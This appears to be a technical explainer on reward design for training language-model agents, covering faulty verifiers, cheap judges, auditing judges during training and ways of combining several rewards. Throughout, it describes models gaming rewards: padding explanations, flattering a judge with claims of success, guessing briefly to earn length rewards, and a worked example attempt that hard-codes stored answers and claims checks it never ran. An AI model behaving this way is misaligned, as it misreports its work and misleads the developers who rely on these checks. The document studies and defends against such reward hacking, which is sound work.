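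Egashira and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in arithmetic tasks, according to Gupta and Joshi. They made the checker accept wrong answers that contained a chosen feature. When the feature was the word "python", the share of correct answers fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the feature was opening with "Certainly", the share levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not learn to exploit a feature that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how much extra reward the feature earned and how often the model already produced it before training.

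Reward errors can also arise without anyone adding them deliberately. *PROBE* (2026) describes training an auditing model that tries to make other agents break rules. Part of the model's reward comes from a judge. Between checkpoints, the violations of one rule reported by the judge rose from 133 to 302, but an exact check for the same violation confirmed none of them.

Some consistent errors are harder to exploit because they depend on the particular task rather than on a feature of the attempt. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), lenient test suites inflated the training reward by about eight points but barely changed accuracy on other problems.

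### Cheap verifiers that worked

In September 2026, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues published *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, the broadest comparison of judges as training rewards discussed here. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical questions from HealthBench, and also trained the 8-billion model on legal and financial questions from PRBench. Every question had a weighted rubric. They screened 52 judges, chose 12 for training, and used three expensive models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) to score the results.

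The table shows selected judges and the scores on HealthBench's hard questions. Agreement is the share of individual criteria on which the training judge and the reference judges gave the same verdict.

| Training judge | Agreement | Score of the 8B model | Score of the 1.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| GPT oss 20B | 81% | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.34 | 0.27 |
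| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| No training | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |

As a judge, Gemma 4 26B cost about $0.45 per thousand tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6, run with the more careful settings of a reference judge, cost $133. Across all three subjects, 8B models trained with Gemma as the judge scored on average one point below the best result in each comparison and got 95% of the available improvement. The team picked Gemma after seeing the results, so a developer could not have counted on finding it in advance. Choosing the cheapest judge with at least 80% agreement, a rule that needs no training results, lost 2.7 points on average and 6.2 on the mixed medical questions.

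As a judge, Qwen3 8B agreed with the references nearly as often as Gemma 4 26B, yet every model trained with it ended below its starting score. The team could not determine why. Self-judging does not fully explain this, because the two smaller models also got worse. With LFM2 24B as judge, the smallest model's answers shrank from 808 tokens to about one.

Plesner and colleagues did not repeat runs with controlled random seeds, so small differences between judges may be due to chance. They did not train a model with a reference judge or test for reward hacking. The reference judges used the same rubrics as the training judges, so they could not detect what the rubrics left out. This matters because answers to the legal and financial questions grew from about 2,000 tokens to nearly the 5,000-token limit, and the added text could be useful detail or padding.

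### Verifiers compared with an exact standard

In November 2026, Arunkumar V and colleagues studied a much narrower task, for which they could compute the true reward. In this task, a model explains a decision made by a gate, which is a list of rules that allow or block an agent's tool calls. The rules depend on ten facts, such as the user's role and whether a message contains passwords. A program scores which facts the explanation cites, penalizing both missing and irrelevant ones. There are only 124,416 combinations of their values, so the program can compute exactly which facts determine each decision.

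The study trained Qwen3-4B, which scored 0.731 before training, for 150 updates against this exact reward and against faulty versions of it. Cells with two numbers show the results of two seeds. The other verifiers had one seed each.

| Verifier | True score after training | Verifier's own score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | 0.932, 0.887 |
| Checks only that the cited facts suffice for the decision | 0.667, 0.639 | 1.000, 0.988 |
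| Checks only for missing facts | 0.692 | 1.000 |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 0.714 | 1.000 |
| Misreads each fact with probability 5% | 0.821 | 0.814 |
| Misreads each fact with probability 15% | 0.678, 0.648 | 0.515, 0.346 |
| Misreads each fact with probability 30% | 0.641 | 0.456 |
| Uses an outdated rule list | 0.875, 0.840 | 0.619, 0.458 |
| Language model reads the explanation | 0.865 | 1.000 |

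The second and third verifiers erred towards approval because they ignored irrelevant facts. The model learned to pad its explanations, and in one example it cited eight facts when three determined the decision. The verifier that checked only the decision also erred towards approval, but it gave nearly every attempt the same reward, so 137 of the 150 updates had no signal.

Verifiers that misread facts tended to withhold approval. Arunkumar V and colleagues call their effect dilution because the model did not learn a particular trick. But at error rates of 15% and 30%, the model ended below its starting score, about as low as the models that learned to pad. These verifiers reported low scores, which would prompt a developer to investigate, while the approving verifiers reported near-perfect scores.

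The team also measured each verifier's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. Among updates that had a signal, approving verifiers appeared to do 2.3 times as much damage per unit of selection error (95% interval 1.7 to 7.3). Over whole runs, the sufficiency check and the 15% misreading rate had similar selection errors (0.21 and 0.19) and lowered the true score by similar amounts. The outdated rule list had a selection error of only 0.07 and did little harm, because it scored most explanations too low without changing their order much.

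In ten further runs with different software, the sufficiency check always lowered the score relative to exact training, and in seven the drop exceeded two standard errors. The drops ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, far below the original average of 0.218, and none of the explanations the team tested accounted for the difference. The study only trained models with at most 4 billion parameters, and it trained them to explain decisions, not to carry out long pieces of work.

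### Why both results can hold

Random errors had more chance to cancel in the study by Plesner and colleagues, which used 960 attempts per update, eight for each of 120 questions, and about 96,000 in a full medical run. Arunkumar V and colleagues used eight attempts per update and 1,200 in total. Noise that nearly averages out over 960 attempts can push a model in a random direction when there are only eight. The training method matters too. The 15% misreading rate reduced the true score to 0.083 in an earlier version of the gate experiment, which used smaller groups, a higher learning rate and no limit on update size.

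The studies also differ in what they measure. Plesner and colleagues compare final scores, which can rise even when part of the reward comes from exploitation. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model, for example, ended training better than it began, although its weak judge rewarded many unmet criteria. The approving verifiers in the gate experiment have flaws that are easy for a model to find, since citing another fact takes only a few words. A cheap judge may have no flaw that is as easy to find, or 100 updates may be too few for the policy to find one.

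An inexpensive judge may still be good enough to use in training, but a high agreement rate alone does not show that it is. The language-model judge in the gate experiment gave generous scores but ranked explanations well, and the model trained with it did as well as the average model trained on the exact reward.

### Auditing a verifier during training

A developer can check for both kinds of error with a small set of reliable labels.

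1. **Sample the current policy.** Draw attempts at random from the latest training batches and have people label them, or use a more thorough check if one exists. Give the verifier exactly what it sees in training. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, found that about 31% of correct verdicts became wrong or unusable when a record showed several operations as a single step, and 20% did when it condensed the earlier history.
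2. **Count false positives and false negatives separately.** Two verifiers with the same overall agreement can have very different errors. Read the false positives for shared features, because these are what the policy could learn to produce.
3. **Compare attempts at the same task.** Suppose half the tasks are easy, with 90% good attempts, and half are hard, with 10%. A judge that accepts every attempt at an easy task and refuses every attempt at a hard one agrees with the labels 90% of the time. Its a and b are both 0.1, but every attempt in a group gets the same reward, so GRPO learns nothing.
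4. **Evaluate with a different judge.** The training judge cannot reveal its own blind spots. Other models are only a partial remedy, since Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges made such similar errors that they were worth about two independent votes.
5. **Repeat the audit as the policy changes.** Error rates from an old version may not apply to a new one.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) directly supports the last step. In this study of 35 coding agents on 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, three fixed judges were more likely to accept a failed patch if it came from a stronger agent. The study used test results as its standard, so some of these patches may have been good ones that the tests wrongly rejected. It also compared different agents instead of following one through training.

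Old error rates can even make an estimate worse. A common correction is

true success rate = (share accepted − a) / (1 − a − b)

If a verifier accepts 10% of failed attempts (a = 0.1) and rejects 20% of successful ones (b = 0.2), an acceptance rate of 52% implies a success rate of 60%. If a later rises to 0.2 while true success stays at 60%, the verifier accepts 56% of attempts, and correcting with the old rates gives an estimated success rate of 66%. The correction enlarges a four-point error to almost six. In Li's data, correcting with the previous version's rates raised the average error in comparisons between versions from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

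Between audits, a developer can track the judge on a set of questions with known answers that are kept out of training. The judge scores the agent's responses without seeing the known answers. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) uses such a set to measure the difference between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy. If that difference grows, the judge is accepting more wrong answers or rejecting fewer correct ones.

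### A worked audit

Suppose a team labels all eight attempts at each of 25 randomly chosen tasks, and does the same with new tasks 200 updates later.

| | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Good attempts, of which accepted | 80, of which 64 | 110, of which 99 |
| Bad attempts, of which accepted | 120, of which 12 | 90, of which 27 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 30% |
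| Gap | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Share accepted | 38% | 63% |
| True success rate | 40% | 55% |

The policy has improved by 15 points, less than the 25 that the reward indicates. The false positive rate tripled, but the overall agreement rate fell only from 86% to 81%, so it hardly reveals the problem.

Attempts at the same task tend to fail in similar ways, which widens the 95% interval for the first false positive rate. If all attempts were independent, the interval would be 6% to 17%. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's errors within groups of eight. With that correlation, the 120 bad attempts provide about as much information as 40 independent ones, and the interval is 4% to 23%. The rise between the audits is 20 points, with an interval of roughly 3 to 37. The team can be fairly confident that the verifier is getting worse, but not about how fast. Labelling two attempts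 at each of 100 tasks would take about the same effort and give narrower intervals.

To compare attempts within groups, the team takes one good and one bad attempt from each task that has both, which gives 20 pairs in the first audit. The verifier scores the good attempt higher in 11 pairs, ties in eight and scores the bad one higher in one. Counting each tie as half an error, the selection error is (1 + 4)/20 = 25%. Independent errors would give (a + b)/2 = 15%. The interval around 25% runs from about 11% to 39%, so the difference from 15% may be due to chance. The team needs more pairs before it can conclude that the verifier is weaker within tasks than its average rates suggest.

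If 20 of the 27 false positives in the second audit contain the same unsupported claim that the agent checked every date format, the team has probably found an exploit. It can then correct the verifier, rescore the sample and check that the correction has not made the verifier reject good attempts.

A random sample can easily miss an exploit that is still rare. If the exploit occurs in one attempt in 200, a sample of 200 independent attempts contains no example 37% of the time. The team can therefore label suspicious attempts more often, provided it records the probability of labelling each attempt. If it labels half of the suspicious attempts and 5% of the rest, it counts each labelled suspicious attempt as 2 attempts and each of the other labelled attempts as 20. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that estimates based on known sampling probabilities remain unbiased even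 if the model used to predict the missing labels is wrong.

Frequent audits also need wider intervals. With 20 independent audits, the chance that at least one 95% interval misses the true value is 64%. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) offers intervals that stay valid however often a developer checks them. They are valid because attempts are chosen at random for human review, so a bad judge increases the number of labels needed but does not invalidate the audit.

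## Combining several rewards

In the date-parsing task, C's stored answers pass the final tests, the grounding check cannot detect that B's parser misses a case, and the rubric ranks C first for its polish. Because a single reward can miss such faults, developers often combine several into one number, usually with a weighted sum like the one that combines a rubric's criteria. Suppose a designer gives the final tests a weight of 0.5, grounding precision 0.3 and the first rubric 0.2.

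| Attempt | Tests | Grounding | Rubric | Weighted sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.96 | +1.24 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.46 | −0.73 |
| C | 1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.82 | +0.69 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.34 | −1.20 |

The combined reward puts A alone in first place, which neither the tests nor the rubric did separately, but it puts C, the cheat, second. C loses only 0.18 for its three unsupported claims and gets 0.5 from the tests. With the rubric's weight fixed at 0.2, B would overtake C only if the tests' weight fell below 0.275, and D, which repaired nothing, would then get more than 0.56.

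### Multiplying instead of adding

In a sum, a high score on one component can make up for a low score on another. Multiplying the components prevents this. Multiplying the test result by grounding precision gives rewards of 1, 0, 0.4 and 0 for A to D, and C's advantage drops to +0.12. This is a form of gating, in which one component adds nothing to the reward unless another is satisfied.

But gating brings back zero rewards, so B and D tie again. If every attempt fails the tests, the group gives no signal, however much the notes differ. Using the share of passed tests would separate B from D, but it has the same drawbacks as partial credit within a test suite. Gating also compounds false negatives. If three independent gates each reject a good attempt 10% of the time, 27% of good attempts earn nothing.

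### Stated and effective weights

GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so a component affects the advantages only if it differs between attempts. Its influence depends on its weight times its standard deviation within the group. In the example, the tests, grounding and rubric have standard deviations of 0.5, 0.26 and 0.3, which give 0.25, 0.078 and 0.06 when multiplied by their weights. The weights are in a ratio of 50 to 30 to 20, but the components' contributions to the spread are in a ratio of about 64 to 20 to 15.

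These effective weights change from group to group. If all four attempts pass the tests, their test rewards are equal and only the note affects their advantages. A correct repair with a below-average note then gets a negative advantage, and the update discourages both the repair and the note. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that correct attempts can get negative advantages whenever a composite reward includes components other than correctness.

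Differences in scale make the problem worse. As Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, point out, the variance by which GRPO scales a sum is itself a sum:

variance of the total = sum of the components' variances + 2 × sum of the covariances between pairs

In their example with three rewards, the one with the largest numerical range supplies 91% of this total, although it is almost unrelated to the other two. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, found a similar imbalance in training. They combined a reward for agreeing with the model's other answers, which lies between 0 and 1, with a reward on a different scale for the model's confidence in its own words. When they added the two directly, the confidence reward contributed roughly ten times as much to the gradient as the agreement reward.

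### Normalizing each reward first

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, proposed a remedy at the chip company NVIDIA. Their method, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization, normalizes each reward rₖ within the group before adding it with its weight wₖ:

Aₖ = (rₖ − group mean of rₖ) / group standard deviation of rₖ

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ

final advantage = (A − batch mean of A) / batch standard deviation of A

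After the first step, every component that varies has a standard deviation of 1, so the spread it contributes equals its weight. The last step keeps the advantages from growing as the designer adds rewards. The table shows the calculation for the four attempts, treated as the whole batch.

| Attempt | Tests | Grounding | Rubric | Weighted sum | Final advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.00 | +0.58 | +0.33 | +0.74 | +1.42 |
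| B | −1.00 | +0.58 | +0.33 | −0.26 | −0.50 |
| C | +1.00 | −1.73 | +1.00 | +0.18 | +0.35 |
| D | −1.00 | +0.58 | −1.67 | −0.66 | −1.27 |

C's advantage falls from 0.69 to 0.35 because its poor grounding now counts at the full weight of 0.3. The advantage remains positive, so training would still reinforce the stored answers, though less strongly.

Liu and colleagues argue for GDPO on the grounds that GRPO loses information. Suppose a task has two yes-or-no rewards and two attempts, one of which earns neither reward. GRPO gives the other attempt the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both, while GDPO's weighted sum is twice as large if it earns both. But dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences, and GDPO does this for every component. For example, a rubric score of 0.81 in a group with three scores of 0.80 is normalized to +1.73.

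In tool-calling experiments with five runs per method, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached an average accuracy of 32.8% with GDPO, compared with 30.2% with GRPO. A 3-billion-parameter model reached 40.9% with GDPO, compared with 39.2% with GRPO. Training with a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation failed to teach the required format.

Liu and colleagues also trained three models on competition mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on AIME, a hard mathematics contest, followed by the share of answers that exceeded the limit.

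| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 91.5% too long | 23.1%, 10.8% too long | 29.4%, 6.5% too long |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 85.6% too long | 50.2%, 2.1% too long | 53.1%, 0.2% too long |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 71.3% too long | 54.6%, 2.5% too long | 56.9%, 0.1% too long |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures, but every model ended less accurate than it started. The training curves show why accuracy fell. Both methods reached nearly the maximum length reward within about 100 updates, while the correctness reward dropped.

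Other researchers have found smaller benefits. In Hu and colleagues' programming experiments, GDPO's average over four benchmarks was within 0.2 points of GRPO's for models with up to 3 billion parameters and 1.6 points higher at 7 billion. In a tool-calling experiment with new prompts, described below, GRPO matched or slightly beat GDPO with two and with four rewards. Equalizing the spread of the rewards seems to help in some mixtures, but it is not a general improvement.

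### Rewards that overlap

Equal spread does not make the rewards independent. If two rubric criteria always agree and each has a weight of 0.2, together they act like one criterion with a weight of 0.4. More generally, after each reward has been normalized,

covariance of the sum with reward k = wₖ + Σ wⱼρⱼₖ, summed over the other rewards j

where ρⱼₖ is the correlation between rewards j and k. In the date-parsing group, grounding has a correlation of −0.58 with both the tests and the rubric. Its covariance with the sum is therefore 0.3 − 0.58 × 0.5 − 0.58 × 0.2, or about −0.10. The designer gave grounding a positive weight, yet within this group better grounding goes with a slightly lower advantage, because C does well on everything else.

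In *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) tested a correction called WAS-PO. It converts the normalized rewards into uncorrelated components, each as close as possible to one of the original rewards, then applies the designer's weights to these components. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call tools, with rewards for accuracy, format, length and the structure of the call.

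| Rewards | Training reward, WAS-PO against GDPO | Accuracy on new prompts: GRPO | GDPO | WAS-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.5% lower | 0.479 | 0.474 | 0.457 |
| Three | 3.8% higher | 0.397 | 0.446 | 0.438 |
| Four | 3.9% higher | 0.519 | 0.516 | 0.486 |

The last row's accuracy figures come from only two runs. With three and four rewards, WAS-PO raised the training reward but not accuracy on new prompts. It also normalizes over the whole batch instead of within each group, so the experiment does not show which of its changes raised the training reward.

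The correction can even reverse a reward. With two rewards weighted a and b, where a is larger, the lighter one gets a negative weight if their correlation exceeds

2ab / (a² + b²)

For weights of 1 and 0.3, this threshold is 0.55. A school-mathematics experiment used those weights for correctness and format. Only correct answers could earn the format reward, so the two rewards had a correlation of about 0.98 early in training. WAS-PO then applied weights of about 2.94 to correctness and −2.01 to format. The model learned to give correct answers in the wrong format, so the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising.

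Olaleye and colleagues do not recommend WAS-PO for improving accuracy on new prompts, and they advise developers to merge rewards that measure nearly the same thing. They also note that overlap between rewards is not a distortion, and needs no correction, if the designer wants to maximize the weighted sum of the raw rewards.

### Compromises that no fixed weights reach

A weighted sum of rewards has a limitation that normalization cannot remove. Suppose an agent can write three kinds of note, and its designer wants notes that are complete and brief.

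| Note | Completeness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Full explanation | 1 | 0 |
| One line | 0 | 1 |
| Short paragraph | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If completeness has weight w and brevity has weight 1 − w, the long note gets a reward of w, the empty note gets 1 − w, and the short paragraph gets 0.4. Either the long note or the empty one always gets at least 0.5, so no choice of w gives the short paragraph the highest reward. The designer may still want it, since it is the only note that is neither empty nor too long. On a graph of the two scores, the paragraph lies below the straight line between the other two notes, and maximizing a weighted sum can only select points on the outer edge. If the paragraph scored 0.6 on both, any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

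An agent that wrote the full explanation half the time and one line the other half would average 0.5 on both measures, better than the paragraph. But each reader gets only one note, so the averages aren't all that matters. A reward rule applied to each attempt separately can account for this. If the reward is the smaller of the two scores, the full explanation and the single line each earn 0, and the paragraph earns 0.4.

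### Thresholds, penalties and changing weights

A threshold is another rule of this kind. Suppose the test result counts only if grounding precision is at least 0.8. A then earns 1 and the others 0, so C's advantage becomes −0.58. But the agent could keep the stored answers, delete the unsupported claims from its note and earn full reward. The threshold therefore discourages the careless note more reliably than it discourages the hard-coding. It also gives no credit for raising precision from 0.4 to 0.7, or for raising it above 0.8.

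On the 7-billion-parameter model, Liu and colleagues compared reducing the length reward's weight with giving that reward only to correct answers. Reducing the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 points, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit. With the conditional reward, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%. The share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the original 85.6%. Changing the weight also had a more predictable effect under the conditional reward.

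A penalty can enforce a minimum average instead of a minimum for each attempt:

reward = r₁ − λ(c − r₂)

The required average of r₂ is c, and the penalty's strength λ rises while the average is below c and falls when it is above c. The designer therefore doesn't have to guess a weight. But at any fixed λ, the formula is a weighted sum plus a constant, so it has the same limitation as other weighted sums. An agent can also meet the required average even if some attempts fall far short of it.

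Other methods change the weights during training. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) extends GDPO by multiplying each reward's weight by a factor based on how far the policy has mastered that reward, and *DVAO* (2026) adapts the weights to the rewards' variance. Such schedules can shift training toward harder aims, but a skill may fade once its weight falls. Changing the weights also makes the total reward an inconsistent measure of progress. The schedule tested on programming problems switched from pass rates to all-or-nothing reward and did no better than using all-or-nothing reward throughout.

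### Mixtures that developers have published

Hu and colleagues trained models to write programs with a seven-part reward.

| Component | Weight |
|---|---|
| Required answer format | 0.05 |
| Valid syntax | 0.05 |
| Successful compilation | 0.05 |
| Runs without an error | 0.25 |
| Passes every test | 0.60 |
| Similar structure to a reference program | 0.30 |
| Faster than the reference, if it passes | 0.20 |

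A program that fails a test earns at most 0.70, while a correctly formatted program that passes every test earns at least 1, so the passing program always ranks higher. The weights still give substantial reward for easier achievements. On a test set of only 228 problems, training the 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO raised the share of its programs that ran without an error from 80.7% to 85.5%, but the share that passed every test rose only from 14.9% to 15.8%. With CorrGRPO, which replaces the covariances in GRPO's scaling with correlations, the share that ran without an error stayed at 80.7%, but the share that passed every test rose to 24.1%. CorrGRPO multiplies all advantages in a group by a common factor, so it changes how much each task counts, not the balance between rewards within a group.

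In *SWE-RM* (2025), Shum, Hui and colleagues combine tests with a learned scorer for software repairs. The scorer is a 30-billion-parameter model that reads the whole attempt and gives a score s between 0 and 1 for how likely the repair is to be correct. The reward is

- 1 + s if the repair passes the tests
- s if it fails them
- −0.5 + s if the agent did not finish

A passing attempt therefore never earns less than a failing one, and s separates attempts with the same test result. If the scorer gave A, B, C and D scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1, their rewards would be 1.9, 0.7, 1.6 and 0.1, so B would no longer tie with D.

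The model trained on this mixture solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for the model trained on tests alone. It also led by 1.5 to 2.5 points on four other benchmarks. A model trained on the learned score alone improved faster at first but ended up weaker than the one trained on the mixture. The mixture's gains are consistent, but the scorer learned from attempts labelled by test results, so it is not an independent check.

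Shum and colleagues compared two early scorers that were about equally good at picking the best of many attempts, but training went smoothly with one and collapsed with the other. The scorer whose training run collapsed was worse at telling successes from failures in general, and its scores matched the true success rates much less closely. On Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the model scored 15.0% after training with a poorly calibrated scorer as the only reward, compared with 30.0% after training with tests alone.

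*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report by the Qwen Team, describes a model that simulates the environments agents work in, for example by predicting what a command will print. A judge rates each prediction from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, and the average times 5 gives a rubric score between 5 and 25. For some tasks, a program also checks the prediction and gives it 0 or 25. The team weights the two scores 9 to 1 in favor of the rubric, and says the exact checks reduce reward hacking.

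The model learned to hack the reward by putting praise into its predictions, such as a statement that an operation had succeeded with every field filled in correctly. The team responded with three measures at once. It relied on the exact checks, told the judge to require exact matches where only one output was possible, and showed the judge only the prediction. The alternative rewards described in the report replace the whole design, so they do not show how much the exact checks contributed.

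### When an exact component works as an anchor

The exact check is a weak anchor by itself, whether the 9 to 1 ratio refers to weights or to shares of the training tasks. If it refers to weights, failing the check lowers the reward by 2.5 points, while raising the judge's average rating by one level adds 4.5. Flattery that gains a little over half a level therefore makes up for a wrong prediction. If the ratio refers to shares of the tasks, most tasks have no exact check.

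*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested such mixtures by training Qwen3 models on mathematics with one reward for correct answers and a second that was easier to earn. In one experiment, the second reward went to answers under 200 tokens. In the other, it went to any negative answer, as it might with a flawed checker, although the correct answer is negative in only about 5% of the problems. The table shows the share of problems that the model solved in at least one of four tries.

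| Training reward | Short answers: 1.7B | Short answers: 4B | Negative answers: 1.7B | Negative answers: 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 14.0% | 7.6% | 14.0% | 7.6% |
| Correctness only | 48.1% | 63.4% | 48.1% | 63.4% |
| Equal weights | 13.8% | 22.0% | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 second reward | 20.2% | 21.3% | 4.0% | 61.6% |
| Each reward normalized first | 15.1% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 2.1% |
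| Adaptive penalty | 14.0% | 22.2% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Smaller of the two rewards | 14.2% | 21.9% | 38.7% | 5.1% |
| Second reward gated on correctness | 45.3% | 58.1% | 49.4% | 63.2% |

Both components are exact, since a program can count tokens and check signs without error. Even so, under most of the ungated rules in the first experiment, answers shrank to about nine tokens, just enough for a bare guess.

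The easier reward can dominate training because it is more certain. Suppose an honest solution earns only the correctness reward, with probability p, while a short guess always earns the length reward and is almost never right. With equal weights of 1, the guess earns 1 and the honest solution earns p on average. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for length, the honest solution earns 0.9p and should win whenever p is above 11%. But on hard problems, GRPO cancels the effect of the smaller weight when it divides by the standard deviation. If four attempts are all wrong and only one is short, the short one gets an advantage of +1.73, however small the weight of the length reward. As guesses become more common, more groups contain no correct answer, and the length reward comes to dominate. With the smaller model and negative answers, this happened at every length-reward weight Li and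 colleagues tried between 0.1 and 0.5, though it took longer at smaller weights.

Taking the smaller of the two rewards gives no reward to a short wrong answer, but it also gives none to a long correct one. Before training, only 0.6% of the smaller model's answers were both correct and short. Lucky guesses were the easiest way to get any reward, and the model learned to guess.

The gate that worked gives partial credit to correct answers that lack the second quality:

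reward = r₁ × (1 + λr₂) / (1 + λ)

Here r₁ is correctness and r₂ the second reward. With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0, a correct long one 0.5 and a correct short one 1. The models trained this way gave answers 33% and 44% shorter than the models trained on correctness alone, but the share of problems they solved was 3 to 5 points lower. On programming tasks with a reward for fast programs, the gate kept the pass rate at the level of test-only training, while summing the two rewards reduced it from 32.5% to 9.6% for the smaller model.

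Li and colleagues chose the gating reward by training briefly on each reward alone and picking the one that changed the model least. This method selected correctness every time, but they acknowledge that a small change does not prove a reward matches the true aim. They also designed the second rewards to be easy to exploit, and their largest model has 30 billion parameters. The experiments explain how a policy learns to earn the easier reward component, but they don't measure how often this happens in commercial training.

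An exact component is a good anchor for a combined reward only if it measures the main aim, the agent can't offset it with other rewards, and it differs between the attempts in a group. Shum and colleagues' mixture always ranks a pass at least as high as a failure, but when every attempt fails, the learned score alone determines the advantages. This is useful if the scorer is accurate but risky otherwise. The gain on HotpotQA from adding an evidence reward to the answer reward likewise depended on an evidence check that was hard to fool.

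Two inexact rewards can limit each other's errors for a while if they fail in different ways. In Joarder and colleagues' experiments, a small model trained on either agreement or confidence alone eventually solved none of the problems in a school-mathematics test. Training on both lasted longer but still broke down after about 240 updates. When the team also limited changes to the tokens driving the collapse, the model kept about 89% of its peak accuracy to the end of the run at 340 updates.

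In the date-parsing task, C exploits the exact component. Gating the grounding reward on the tests with λ = 1 gives A to D rewards of 1, 0, 0.7 and 0, so C keeps an advantage of +0.63. Adding random dates to the final tests is far more effective because C then fails them. Under the original weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, C then earns 0.32, less than B's 0.46 and D's 0.34.
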